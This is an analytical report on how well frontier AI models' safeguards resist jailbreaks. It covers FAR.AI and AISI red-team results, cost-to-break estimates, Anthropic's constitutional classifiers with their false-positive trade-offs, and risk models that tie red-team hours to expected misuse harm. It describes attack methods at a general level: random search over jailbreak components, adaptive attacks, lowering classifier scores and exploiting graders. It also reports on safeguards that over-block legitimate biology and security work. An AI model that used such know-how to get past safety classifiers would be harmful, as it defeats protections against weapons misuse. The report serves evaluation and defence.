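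The missing biological jailbreaks may be partly due to errors by FAR.AI's automated judges. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that, on 600 answers labelled by FAR.AI's staff, the judges missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the other answers. If the misses were spread evenly across requests, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% score needed to count. In biology the judges missed a third of the jailbreaks, so under the same assumption even a perfect attack would score only about 67%. The misses must be somewhat uneven, because FAR.AI did find ten universal biological jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3, but its counts are probably still too low.

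It is unknown how often the judges miss jailbreaks of the strongest models, because none of the 200 hand-labelled answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a jailbreak.

FAR.AI's staff checked whether the harmful answers were specific enough for an expert to assess, but left assessing their accuracy for later versions. The results therefore show which safeguards failed, but are much weaker evidence of how much the answers would have helped someone build a weapon.

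### How FAR.AI turns attacks into dollars

The $58 and $278 are averages that FAR.AI calculated by dividing its spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies total spending of about $3,700 on the random search against Grok and $5,000 on the one against Gemini. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it, so FAR.AI also estimates what such an attacker would expect to spend in an appendix to *AI Security Leaderboard*.

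The imagined attacker takes candidate attacks from the pool in random order. He tries each one on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. He tests each remaining attack on 103 requests, including the first eight, and stops when an attack passes this longer test. A standard sample-size calculation gives the number 103, which leaves him at most a 5% chance of accepting an attack whose true success rate is 75% and an 80% chance of recognising one that works 85% of the time.

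His expected cost is then

cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*V* / *W*) × *R*,

where *c* is the average price of an attempt, *s* the share of candidates that survive the short test, *V* the number of candidates in the pool and *W* the number expected to pass both tests. *R* corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 when the successful attacks are all different and grows as they become variations on one idea, so ten versions of a single weakness count for less than ten separate weaknesses.

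As a hypothetical example, suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and a fifth of the candidates survive the short test. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27 attempts per candidate, at a cost of $1.35. If 20 of 1,000 candidates would pass both tests, he tries about 50 before he succeeds and spends $67.50. If the 20 are so alike that *R* is 2, the estimate doubles to $135.

The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends heavily on the kind of attacker FAR.AI assumes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a plain average of $24 for cyber misuse of Grok 4.5. An attacker who first screens candidate jailbreaks with a short test pays $206, and one who skips the test and runs all 103 requests every time pays $954. The highest figure is about forty times the lowest, although the model and its safeguards are the same. The figures include only what the developer charges for using the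 model, not the attacker's labour or the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit. FAR.AI therefore uses them to compare models, not to estimate what an attacker without its tools would pay.

When no attack works, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI then uses the rule of three to replace *W* with 3, which means an attacker would have to go through at least a third of the pool on average. FAR.AI estimates that this search would cost $14,200.

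This is a bound on average spending. If the true average were exactly $14,200, an attacker would have about a 39% chance of succeeding by the time he had spent $7,100.

The $14,200 bound is also oddly constant. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports it for all twelve combinations of model and domain in which nothing worked, although the formula depends on each model's price. The bound also hardly changes when FAR.AI changes how the attacker screens candidates. Screening should save a lot of money against a model that resists nearly everything, because the attacker would drop almost every candidate after 8 attempts instead of 103. The constancy suggests that the bound includes the cost of 103 attempts for every candidate. If so, the bound for an attacker who screens could be up to thirteen times lower, at around $1,100.

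The raw counts are a safer basis for comparison than the dollar figures. None of the 1,000 random attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so at 95% confidence fewer than 0.3% of such attacks would be. The rate was 6.3% for Grok 4.5 and 1.8% for Gemini, which is at least 21 and 6 times higher than for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The same calculation for the expert's 500 attacks gives factors of about 130 and 77, but these are less certain because the attacks share many building blocks and so amount to fewer than 500 independent trials. FAR.AI's claim of a hundredfold gap is plausible for Grok, but the evidence supports a smaller gap for Gemini.

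Even when a test finds no working jailbreaks, there may also be many that nobody has tried. FAR.AI's jailbreak building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If 0.3% of those combinations worked against Fable 5, there would be more than 300,000 working attacks, yet a random sample of 1,000 combinations would miss them all about one time in twenty.

### Why experts can break models that pass FAR.AI's test

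GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of the two methods producing different results. AISI's researchers jailbroke it in six hours in the spring, but FAR.AI found no jailbreaks when it tested the model in the week of June 29.

An easier definition of success does not explain this, because AISI's standard for success was higher than FAR.AI's. AISI's jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests tested, including tasks with many steps, whereas FAR.AI required only a 75% success rate and used only chat messages with scripted follow-ups.

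The way they search is a better explanation. FAR.AI fixed all its attacks in advance and left out adaptive methods, which repeatedly query the target and adjust the attack to its responses. Such a search is practical for a handful of requests but not for hundreds of attacks on hundreds of requests. FAR.AI acknowledges in *AI Security Leaderboard* that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stall. AISI announced in February 2026 that automated adaptive attacks had broken some of the best-defended systems. Leaving these methods out greatly limits what anyone can conclude about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though it hardly affects the verdict on Grok and Gemini, which failed against the fixed attacks.

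AISI's experts may also know far more about their target than an outsider would. When they tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. They could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off individual protections so they could study the others separately. An equally skilled attacker without this help would presumably need longer, but how much longer is unknown. This is a serious gap, since the attacker could need twice as long or fifty times as long.

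The tests also took place at different times. AISI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch, and OpenAI acted on the reported attacks before releasing the model, so FAR.AI tested a product that AISI had already helped to repair. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several updates after AISI's report, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version withstood attack, according to The Decoder. Still, AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol in every round, so dealing with earlier attacks did not stop it from finding more.

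Both results can be true because they concern different attackers. FAR.AI's result concerns someone who tries public techniques more or less at random, and the best models resist that attacker well. AISI's concerns a specialist with time, inside knowledge and the freedom to learn from failure. If the specialist's time costs $200 an hour, six hours cost $1,200. That is less than a tenth of FAR.AI's $14,200 bound, so the bound doesn't indicate what a specialist would have to spend.

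Neither organisation tested the attackers in between, determined people with some skill but no inside access. These attackers may well matter most for biological weapons, and the evidence about them is indirect.

### Do more capable models resist better by themselves?

If more capable models were also more robust, developers could count on getting some of the extra robustness without separate work. Davies recalls that people once hoped a smarter model would understand the situation well enough that nobody could talk it into doing harm.

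His team's data give little support to the hope. They come from a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked many models. AISI compared how often a selection of these attacks succeeded on each model with the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, so differences in GPQA scores account for about a tenth of the differences in robustness. The correlation is positive, at about 0.31, so more capable models did slightly better. This small advantage may not come from capability, because companies that build the most capable models may also spend more on protecting them.

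GPQA is a flawed measure of capability, as Davies acknowledges, and the data predate the models of 2026. But later results support the same conclusion. When FAR.AI compared Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3, the newer model no longer had the older one's ten biological jailbreaks, but it had at least as many jailbreaks in each of the other four domains. Under random search, it had more universal jailbreaks overall than Grok 4.3.

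OpenAI's models show a similar pattern in refusals. OpenAI tests how each model handles severe biological requests without help from classifiers. The share of unsafe answers rose from 3.9% for GPT-5.4 to 4.2% for GPT-5.5 and 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls the latest increase a slight regression. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of harmless biology requests that the model refused fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. OpenAI had changed its training data to correct both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals, and the model's added capability did not prevent a tradeoff between them. These figures don't show whether the whole system became easier to misuse, since classifiers also check the answers.

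*Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*, a 2024 paper by Howe and colleagues at FAR.AI, compared language models of very different sizes and found that larger models were not consistently more robust unless they were also trained to resist attacks. The models were small by current standards, so the study is mainly of historical interest, but its conclusion has held up.

In 2025, Panfilov and colleagues had AI models attack one another for *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*. They found that success depended on the capability gap between attacker and target, and that attacks tended to fail once the target was the more capable of the two. This suggests that greater capability would help a model against a fixed attacker. The weak correlation in AISI's data is still compatible with this because the competition's attackers were people. A person who can already outwit a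 model may do so just as easily after a modest improvement in its science scores.

If the capability gap between a model and its attackers' tools is what counts, any protection the model gets from being ahead will fade as those tools improve. AISI estimated in 2026 that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and use to attack other models, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. This is only a rough guide to how quickly the protection would fade, because the lag could be different for jailbreaking, but an advantage measured in months would be a poor substitute for safeguards.

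Greater capability can make a system easier to attack. AISI points out that a monitoring model weaker than the one it guards may not understand everything that passes between that model and an attacker. A developer who upgrades the main model but keeps the old monitor may therefore make the system more vulnerable without changing any safeguards.

A successful jailbreak probably also becomes more useful to an attacker as models become more capable. Earlier research found that jailbroken models often gave worse answers than normal, which offered some accidental protection. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* cites newer work indicating that this loss of quality disappears in more capable models.

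By nearly every account, robustness has risen because developers deliberately worked on it. Davies attributes the fortyfold rise to targeted investment such as separate classifiers and additional training. FAR.AI credits more than a year of iteration on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI, which started in mid-2025. A developer with weak safeguards can therefore improve them without waiting for a better model. But someone has to fund the work again for each release, and Davies adds that his team has found more sophisticated attacks every time the defenders made progress.

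### The newest figures

The most recent robustness figures are those OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* for GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request that the model does not refuse counts as a failure, the failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5% in one generation, a factor of 4.8, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

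OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques, which makes it another improvement from targeted work. The gain appears to be in the model's own refusals, with classifiers and account checks as further obstacles. Without those other safeguards, a failure rate of 8.5% would not delay an attacker for long. Ten independent attempts would give an attacker a 59% chance of at least one success. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI also describes the model as significantly more robust over long tasks, based on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by its own staff and outsiders. These are a developer's tests of its own product, and an independent measurement of how many hours experts need to jailbreak the model would be stronger evidence.

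Capability rose faster over the same generation, at least on one demanding test. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, then asked models to take control of its research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

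AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the test shows what a complete jailbreak might unlock, but not how hard one would be to find. The network was also easier to attack than a well-run real one, because it had no human defenders and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but it called the advance a significant step up and told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

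## How do classifiers buy robustness, and what does it cost users?

Much of the best-defended models' resistance to jailbreaks comes from classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the January 2025 paper that began Anthropic's current line of defences, replayed a sample of red-teamers' prompts against several versions of one model. A version with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and refusal training lowered that only to 14%. An input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. Classifiers also block some harmless requests, and the developer chooses how many.

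### From written rules to a threshold

To build a classifier, Anthropic first writes a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without refusal training then writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and reword these examples, combine them with known jailbreak techniques and generate new attacks. Engineers train the classifier on the results and on ordinary harmless text. When a new threat appears, they can change the constitution and generate new examples.

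The trained classifier scores how likely each request or answer is to be harmful, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. The output classifier updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word), so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers set limits on false positives, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit allowed the classifiers to raise the refusal rate on longer conversations from a public collection by at most half a percentage point.

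Developers can also make classifiers more robust by using more computing power instead of accepting more false positives. In tests at a fixed false-positive rate, larger classifiers and those trained on more data generally caught more attacks.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

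In general, if a share *h* of requests is harmful, the classifier catches a share *r* of those, and its false-positive rate is *f*, then the share of blocked requests that are really harmful is

*hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

In the example this comes to just under 1%, so about 99 of every 100 blocked requests are harmless.

Catching the last few harmful requests can mean blocking a very large number of harmless ones. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold until the classifier catches 99.9% of harmful requests, and this raises the false-positive rate to 1%. The service now blocks 90,000 more harmless requests a day and stops, on average, 0.9 more harmful ones, which is 100,000 harmless requests blocked for each extra harmful one stopped. This might be worth it if a single answer could enable a catastrophe, but it is hard to justify if an attacker needs fifty answers and the classifier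 already stops nearly all of them.

The average false-positive rate also doesn't show which users are affected. False positives fall mostly on people whose work resembles the forbidden topic, such as chemists, doctors and security engineers. Someone who never asks about these subjects may never see one.

### How a wider margin absorbs small bypasses

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses, such as ransomware; high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability); low-risk work that both do, such as scanning public systems; and benign work, such as debugging. For Fable 5, Anthropic aimed to block the first two groups entirely. It also deliberately blocked a large fraction of the low-risk group, and those requests made up much of the classifier margin.

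The margin helps against jailbreaks that only slightly mislead the classifier. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and dangerous requests score at least 80. If it blocks requests that score 80 or more, an attacker who can lower any score by 10 points can get through a dangerous request that would have scored 85. If it blocks requests that score 50 or more, the same trick lowers that request's score to 75, and it is still blocked. The attacker would have to lower the score by more than 35 points to get the request through.

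A wider margin helps much less when the classifier has a blind spot. If an attacker can lower a dangerous request's score to 5, the request passes at either threshold. The margin may therefore do little against the most serious jailbreaks.

### The 2025 classifiers

Anthropic first had people attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

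None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and none answered more than five with similar detail to the unguarded model. But nine reports met the half-detail standard on more than six questions, so a tester who counts a jailbreak as universal when it works on most questions could say that the prototype had several universal jailbreaks. The researchers believe that many of these successes exploited the automated grader, for instance with very long answers that earned points without being very useful.

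They also used the results to estimate how much the safeguards would hinder a long scientific process. Their most successful attacker got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. An attacker who needs a detailed answer at every step, gets one 60% of the time and cannot retry would complete a ten-step process 0.6% of the time and a twenty-step process about 0.004% of the time. Their own model, which also allowed for partial answers, suggested that the chance of success would likewise fall by several orders of magnitude for processes with many steps. The researchers call this an illustration because it assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult.

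The larger problem was that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. At that rate, the service in the earlier example would have refused about 4.4 million requests a day.

Anthropic then built a more practical version, limited to chemical weapons. It refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and required 23.7% more computation. Refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions. The system blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But these were automated attacks from a fixed set, and nobody had spent thousands of hours trying to break this version. The 2025 paper therefore showed strong resistance to human attackers and a low false-positive rate in different systems.

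### The 2026 classifiers

For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, Anthropic had red-teamers attack systems practical to deploy. The older design, with separate input and output classifiers, did much worse than the prototype had. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of these answered all eight, and they took 27 hours to find on average.

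This version refused only 0.073% of live traffic. The two tests used different questions, models and classifiers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the prototype was robust partly because it refused nearly half of all requests.

The jailbreaks that beat the older classifiers often made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. This only partly reassured the researchers, because the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

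One system used an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. This made attacks harder but required 50% more computing. A screening classifier that needs less computing was then added to check all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. Since the screening classifier doesn't block anything itself, it can be oversensitive without inconveniencing users.

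For the final system, the researchers replaced this first classifier with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already done most of it. In training, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not make it flag a whole answer. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores. The two classifiers tended to make different mistakes, so the combination caught more attacks than either did alone.

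| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Attack attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computing. The final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run a model, assuming the older design still added about a quarter, as its practical version did in 2025.

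The improvement for users is smaller than the headline figure suggests. The researchers compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025, a more than sevenfold reduction. But their later version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and refusals fell by about a third from that rate. The final system also refused slightly more often than the two intermediate ones.

The gain in robustness is also uncertain. The older design had 3.7 times as many high-risk jailbreaks per attempt as the final system, but the final system's rate is based on only one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the older design's rate of 0.019. If the two systems were equally robust, a gap at least this large in the final system's favour would still appear about 15% of the time.

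Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none got answers to all eight questions at half the detail. By the rule of three, this supports a lower bound of about 580 hours of comparable effort on the mean time to find such a jailbreak. But the one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, produced answers to at least six of the eight questions. That is 75%, the share FAR.AI requires for a universal jailbreak, although the two evaluations use different graders. If this jailbreak counts as universal, the bound falls to about 370 hours.

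The results also depend on the attackers' skill. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak of the system with two classifiers in sequence either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The final system could therefore be less resistant to such experts than its clean result suggests.

Despite these doubts, the 2026 paper is good evidence that better classifiers can reduce the trade-off between robustness and refusals. The final system refused far fewer requests than the 2025 prototype and still withstood most of the attacks people tried. A developer who only moves the threshold can't reduce refusals without letting more attacks through.

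### Fable 5's margin, from June to September

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with its unusually wide margin, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is not comparable with the 0.05% in the 2026 paper, because one session can contain many requests. A block disrupts the user's work less than an outright refusal would, because an older model answers instead.

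Biology users were affected most. Anthropic sent almost all biology questions to the older model because it no longer trusted a classifier that blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the alternative was to delay the model's release for weeks or months while the company improved the classifier.

Security workers had similar trouble. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the safeguards had sent his routine incident-response and forensic work to the older model. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. The extra classifier that Anthropic added before restoring access on July 1 flagged additional harmless coding requests.

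These false positives also cost Anthropic business. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, then retrained the classifier. In its own testing, biology-related switches to the older model fell by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to people asking about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. The system still redirected questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers could not use Fable 5 for much of their work without separate vetted access.

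The cyber safeguards changed in September with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% reduction in cyber false positives and tells users of its programming tool to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that lets the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic used to block these requests on purpose, so allowing them lowers the number of blocks even if the classifier is no more accurate. The safety margin remained wider than the one on Claude Opus 5, which is less capable at cyber tasks.

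### Did robustness hold as the margin narrowed?

There is some published evidence that it did for cyber misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a test in which an AI model without safeguards plays the attacker. For each task, the attacker can call the target up to 400 times, sees when a classifier blocks it, and can return to an earlier point to try again. A program then checks whether the attacker achieved a concrete goal, such as a ransomware attack in an isolated test environment. Anthropic ran the test eight times per model and found Fable 5.1 "comparably robust" to Fable 5.

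This comparison is useful because the same attacker faced both models and could adapt. But it used only one automated attacker, which the developer built. When Anthropic described a test of this kind in June, it said the tasks were mostly simple and unlike real cyber work.

Outside testers found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours. Its testers ended up with a working exploit in four sessions, but only after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on two of 100 questions with both harmful and legitimate uses, and on none of 100 plainly harmful ones.

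In 74 hours, testers would almost certainly break safeguards that similar testers could break in six hours on average, but they would have nearly a one-in-four chance of missing a jailbreak that takes 50 hours on average to find. These outside tests also did not measure how much the narrower margin mattered, because that would require testing the old safeguards with equal effort. Before its launch, Fable 5 had gone through over 1,000 hours of bounty testing without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress towards one in a short first attempt.

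The definition of a failure changed along with the margin. One of the 11 possible jailbreaks that Trajectory Labs reported was finding and fixing a vulnerability, which Anthropic now permits. The tests can show that Fable 5.1 still blocks the uses Anthropic wants blocked. Whether it was safe to stop blocking the rest depends on how much attackers gain from a model that finds vulnerabilities, which a jailbreak test can't measure.

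The evidence for biology is much weaker. Anthropic says it verified that the retrained classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no catch rate, no hours of red-teaming and no comparison with the old classifier. FAR.AI failed to find a biological jailbreak of Fable 5 in July, but almost every biology question still went to another model then, so that result doesn't show how robust the newer safeguards are. Robustness may well have held, since Anthropic retrained the classifier on more precise rules rather than only raising its threshold. Testing this would require the same skilled attackers to spend the same number of hours on each version, using the same questions.

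## How much must robustness rise when a model becomes more capable?

Expected harm from misuse is *H* = *N* × *b* × *s* × *D*, where *N* is the number of attackers, *b* is the share who get past the safeguards, *s* is their chance of success with the unblocked model, and *D* is the damage per attack. If *N*, *s* or *D* rises with a new model, *b* has to fall by the same factor for the new model to add no more risk than the old one.

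Suppose that 100 people a year try to use an old model for a biological attack, 10% of them get past its safeguards, and 1% of those succeed because of its help. The expected number of successful attacks is 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year. A new model then attracts twice as many attackers and makes those who get past its safeguards five times as likely to succeed. If the safeguards are only as strong as before, the expected number rises to one a year. To bring it back to 0.1, the developer has to cut the share of attackers who get through tenfold, from 10% to 1%. If the average attack also does twice the damage, the share has to fall to 0.5% to keep the expected damage at its old level.

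These numbers are illustrative, but some people expect real increases of this size or more. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to make one. AI assistants could give those skills to orders of magnitude more people, so the risk would rise by orders of magnitude too. The argument assumes that people who gain the skills are as likely to misuse them as people who already have them. The newly skilled could be more dangerous, since today's experts have careers to lose, or less dangerous, since many may lack the patience for laboratory work.

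Other gains in capability require no extra robustness. For example, a model that gets better at drafting contracts leaves *s* for biological weapons unchanged. The required increase is also limited, because an attacker who already has a 50% chance of success can at most double it. Robustness therefore has to rise by the largest factors when a model goes from giving almost no dangerous help to giving some.

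This calculation doesn't work when the older model's success rate is zero. In the UK AI Security Institute's test on a hardened network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The ratio of the new success rate to the old one is therefore undefined, and OpenAI can't use it to work out how much stronger the newer model's safeguards should be. Holding risk constant may also be the wrong aim, because the old risk could have been far below what society would accept, or already above it. In that case, a developer needs an absolute limit on risk as well as a comparison with its last model.

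### From fewer bypasses to a higher cost to break

Testers can measure the cost to break a model more easily than *b*, the share of attackers who get through. To connect the two, suppose that finding a jailbreak costs *c* and that everyone willing and able to spend that much succeeds, while everyone else fails. Then *b* is the share of attackers with a budget of at least *c*.

If that share falls as a power of the cost, then

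*b* = (*c*/*c*₀)^(−α),

where *c*₀ is the smallest budget any attacker has. The exponent α describes how quickly attackers drop out as the cost rises. To make bypasses *k* times rarer, the developer has to multiply the cost by *k*^(1/α). The table shows what it takes to get from 10% of attackers to 1% if the smallest budget is $100. The figures are again illustrative.

| α | Cost at which 10% get through | Cost at which 1% get through | Required rise in cost |
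|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $316 | $1,000 | 3.2 times |
| 1 | $1,000 | $10,000 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | 100 times |

A low α means that a few attackers have far more money than the rest, so a developer has to raise the cost to break enormously to stop them. If budgets follow an exponential distribution with an average of $1,000, very large budgets are rare, and a tenfold cut in bypasses only requires raising the cost from about $2,300 to $4,600. The same cut can therefore require doubling the cost to break or raising it a hundredfold, depending on how attackers' budgets are distributed.

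Very little is known about people who plan mass murder. They do not answer surveys, and those the police catch may be the least careful or the least well funded. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the relevant information is also split between companies, which know how people use their models, and governments, which have intelligence on how many malicious actors there are and what they can do.

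Attackers may also be willing to pay more to jailbreak a more capable model, because the jailbreak unlocks more. If every attacker's budget is five times what it was for the old model, the developer has to raise the cost of a jailbreak fivefold just to keep out the same share of attackers. If the developer also has to cut the share who can afford a jailbreak tenfold, the cost has to rise 50 times if α is 1 and 500 times if α is 0.5.

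The attackers who still bypass the safeguards may also be the most capable. If 90 amateurs each have a 0.1% chance of succeeding with an unblocked model, and ten professionals each have a 5% chance, they would carry out 0.59 successful attacks on average. Safeguards that stop every amateur and no professional make bypasses ten times rarer, but reduce the expected number of successful attacks only to 0.5, or by about 15%. If a professional then publishes the jailbreak, the amateurs can use it too.

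### How red-team effort becomes a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete public method for linking red-team results to risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical developer must show that its AI assistant adds less than some amount *T* of expected harm. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says the aim was to find out what thresholds a developer could set on safeguard metrics for a given level of risk.

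The developer has experts write a set of harmful requests that covers what an attacker would need to know. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to fulfil these requests, and the developer records how long each red-teamer spends and how many requests they get answered. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as an answer from an assistant without safeguards. Bans would interrupt the red-teamers too often, so the developer lets them keep their accounts and tells them when they would have been banned. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that to the red-teamers' recorded time. The result is a curve showing how long an attacker needs to get a given number of requests answered.

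Clymer and colleagues combine this curve with estimates of how long attackers are prepared to work. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the expected damage of a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time that attackers invest, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. The yearly risk is then

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the assistant's uplift. (The printed formula for the first case contains the success curve for an unprotected assistant, which must be a slip.)

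Safeguards enter through the success curve. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day and needs time *E*(*r*) to get *r* of them past the safeguards, then

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*),

where "pre" and "post" mean before and after the developer adds safeguards. In words, an attacker who faces safeguards ends up with the same chance of success as one who doesn't, but only after the extra time spent on evasion. Safeguards reduce risk because some people give up before they get that far.

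As a simplified example, suppose there are ten attempts a year, and anyone who finishes the necessary work has a 10% chance of success.

| Situation | Days of work needed | Share of attackers who persist that long | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 80 | 5% | 0.05 |

The unprotected assistant adds 0.48 attacks a year. The safeguards cut this to 0.03, a sixteenth of that number, by adding 60 days of work.

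How much robustness has to rise depends on whether the more capable model mainly saves attackers time or makes them more likely to succeed. If it shortens the unprotected work from 20 days to 10, the developer has to raise the evasion time by only 17%, from 60 days to 70, to keep the total at 80. If it instead raises the chance of success from 10% to 50%, the share of attackers who persist has to fall from 5% to 1% to offset this. Since 2% would persist for 200 days, the total has to exceed 200 days, so the evasion time has to more than triple, from 60 days to over 180.

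Finding a universal jailbreak for the most robust system in AISI's 2025 report took seven hours, which would add about one working day to the example's 20-day project. If it took ten times as long, 70 hours, it would add about nine days. An assistant that saves an attacker 180 days remains worth jailbreaking until doing so takes 180 days, or about 200 times as long as the measured seven hours. Novices would need longer than AISI's experts, but a tenfold rise from a low starting point may still stop few attackers who already plan to work for months.

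### The example figures and the weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Risk takes three months to cross the limit, because attackers still have to do the rest of the work. The hypothetical developer promises to respond within one month, so it has time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. The one-month deadline and the simulation's settings are examples. The method doesn't cover attacks that take only a few days or a few requests, for which a one-month response would be far too slow.

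The paper calls the calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and says that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. Too much caution would burden companies needlessly with evaluations that keep "crying wolf".

One doubtful assumption is that the number of attempts per year is fixed. A more capable assistant may tempt people who would otherwise never have tried, as in the first example, where *N* doubles. The simulation likewise assumes that a published jailbreak leaves the number of attempts unchanged. A developer can enter a higher number but has to guess how much higher.

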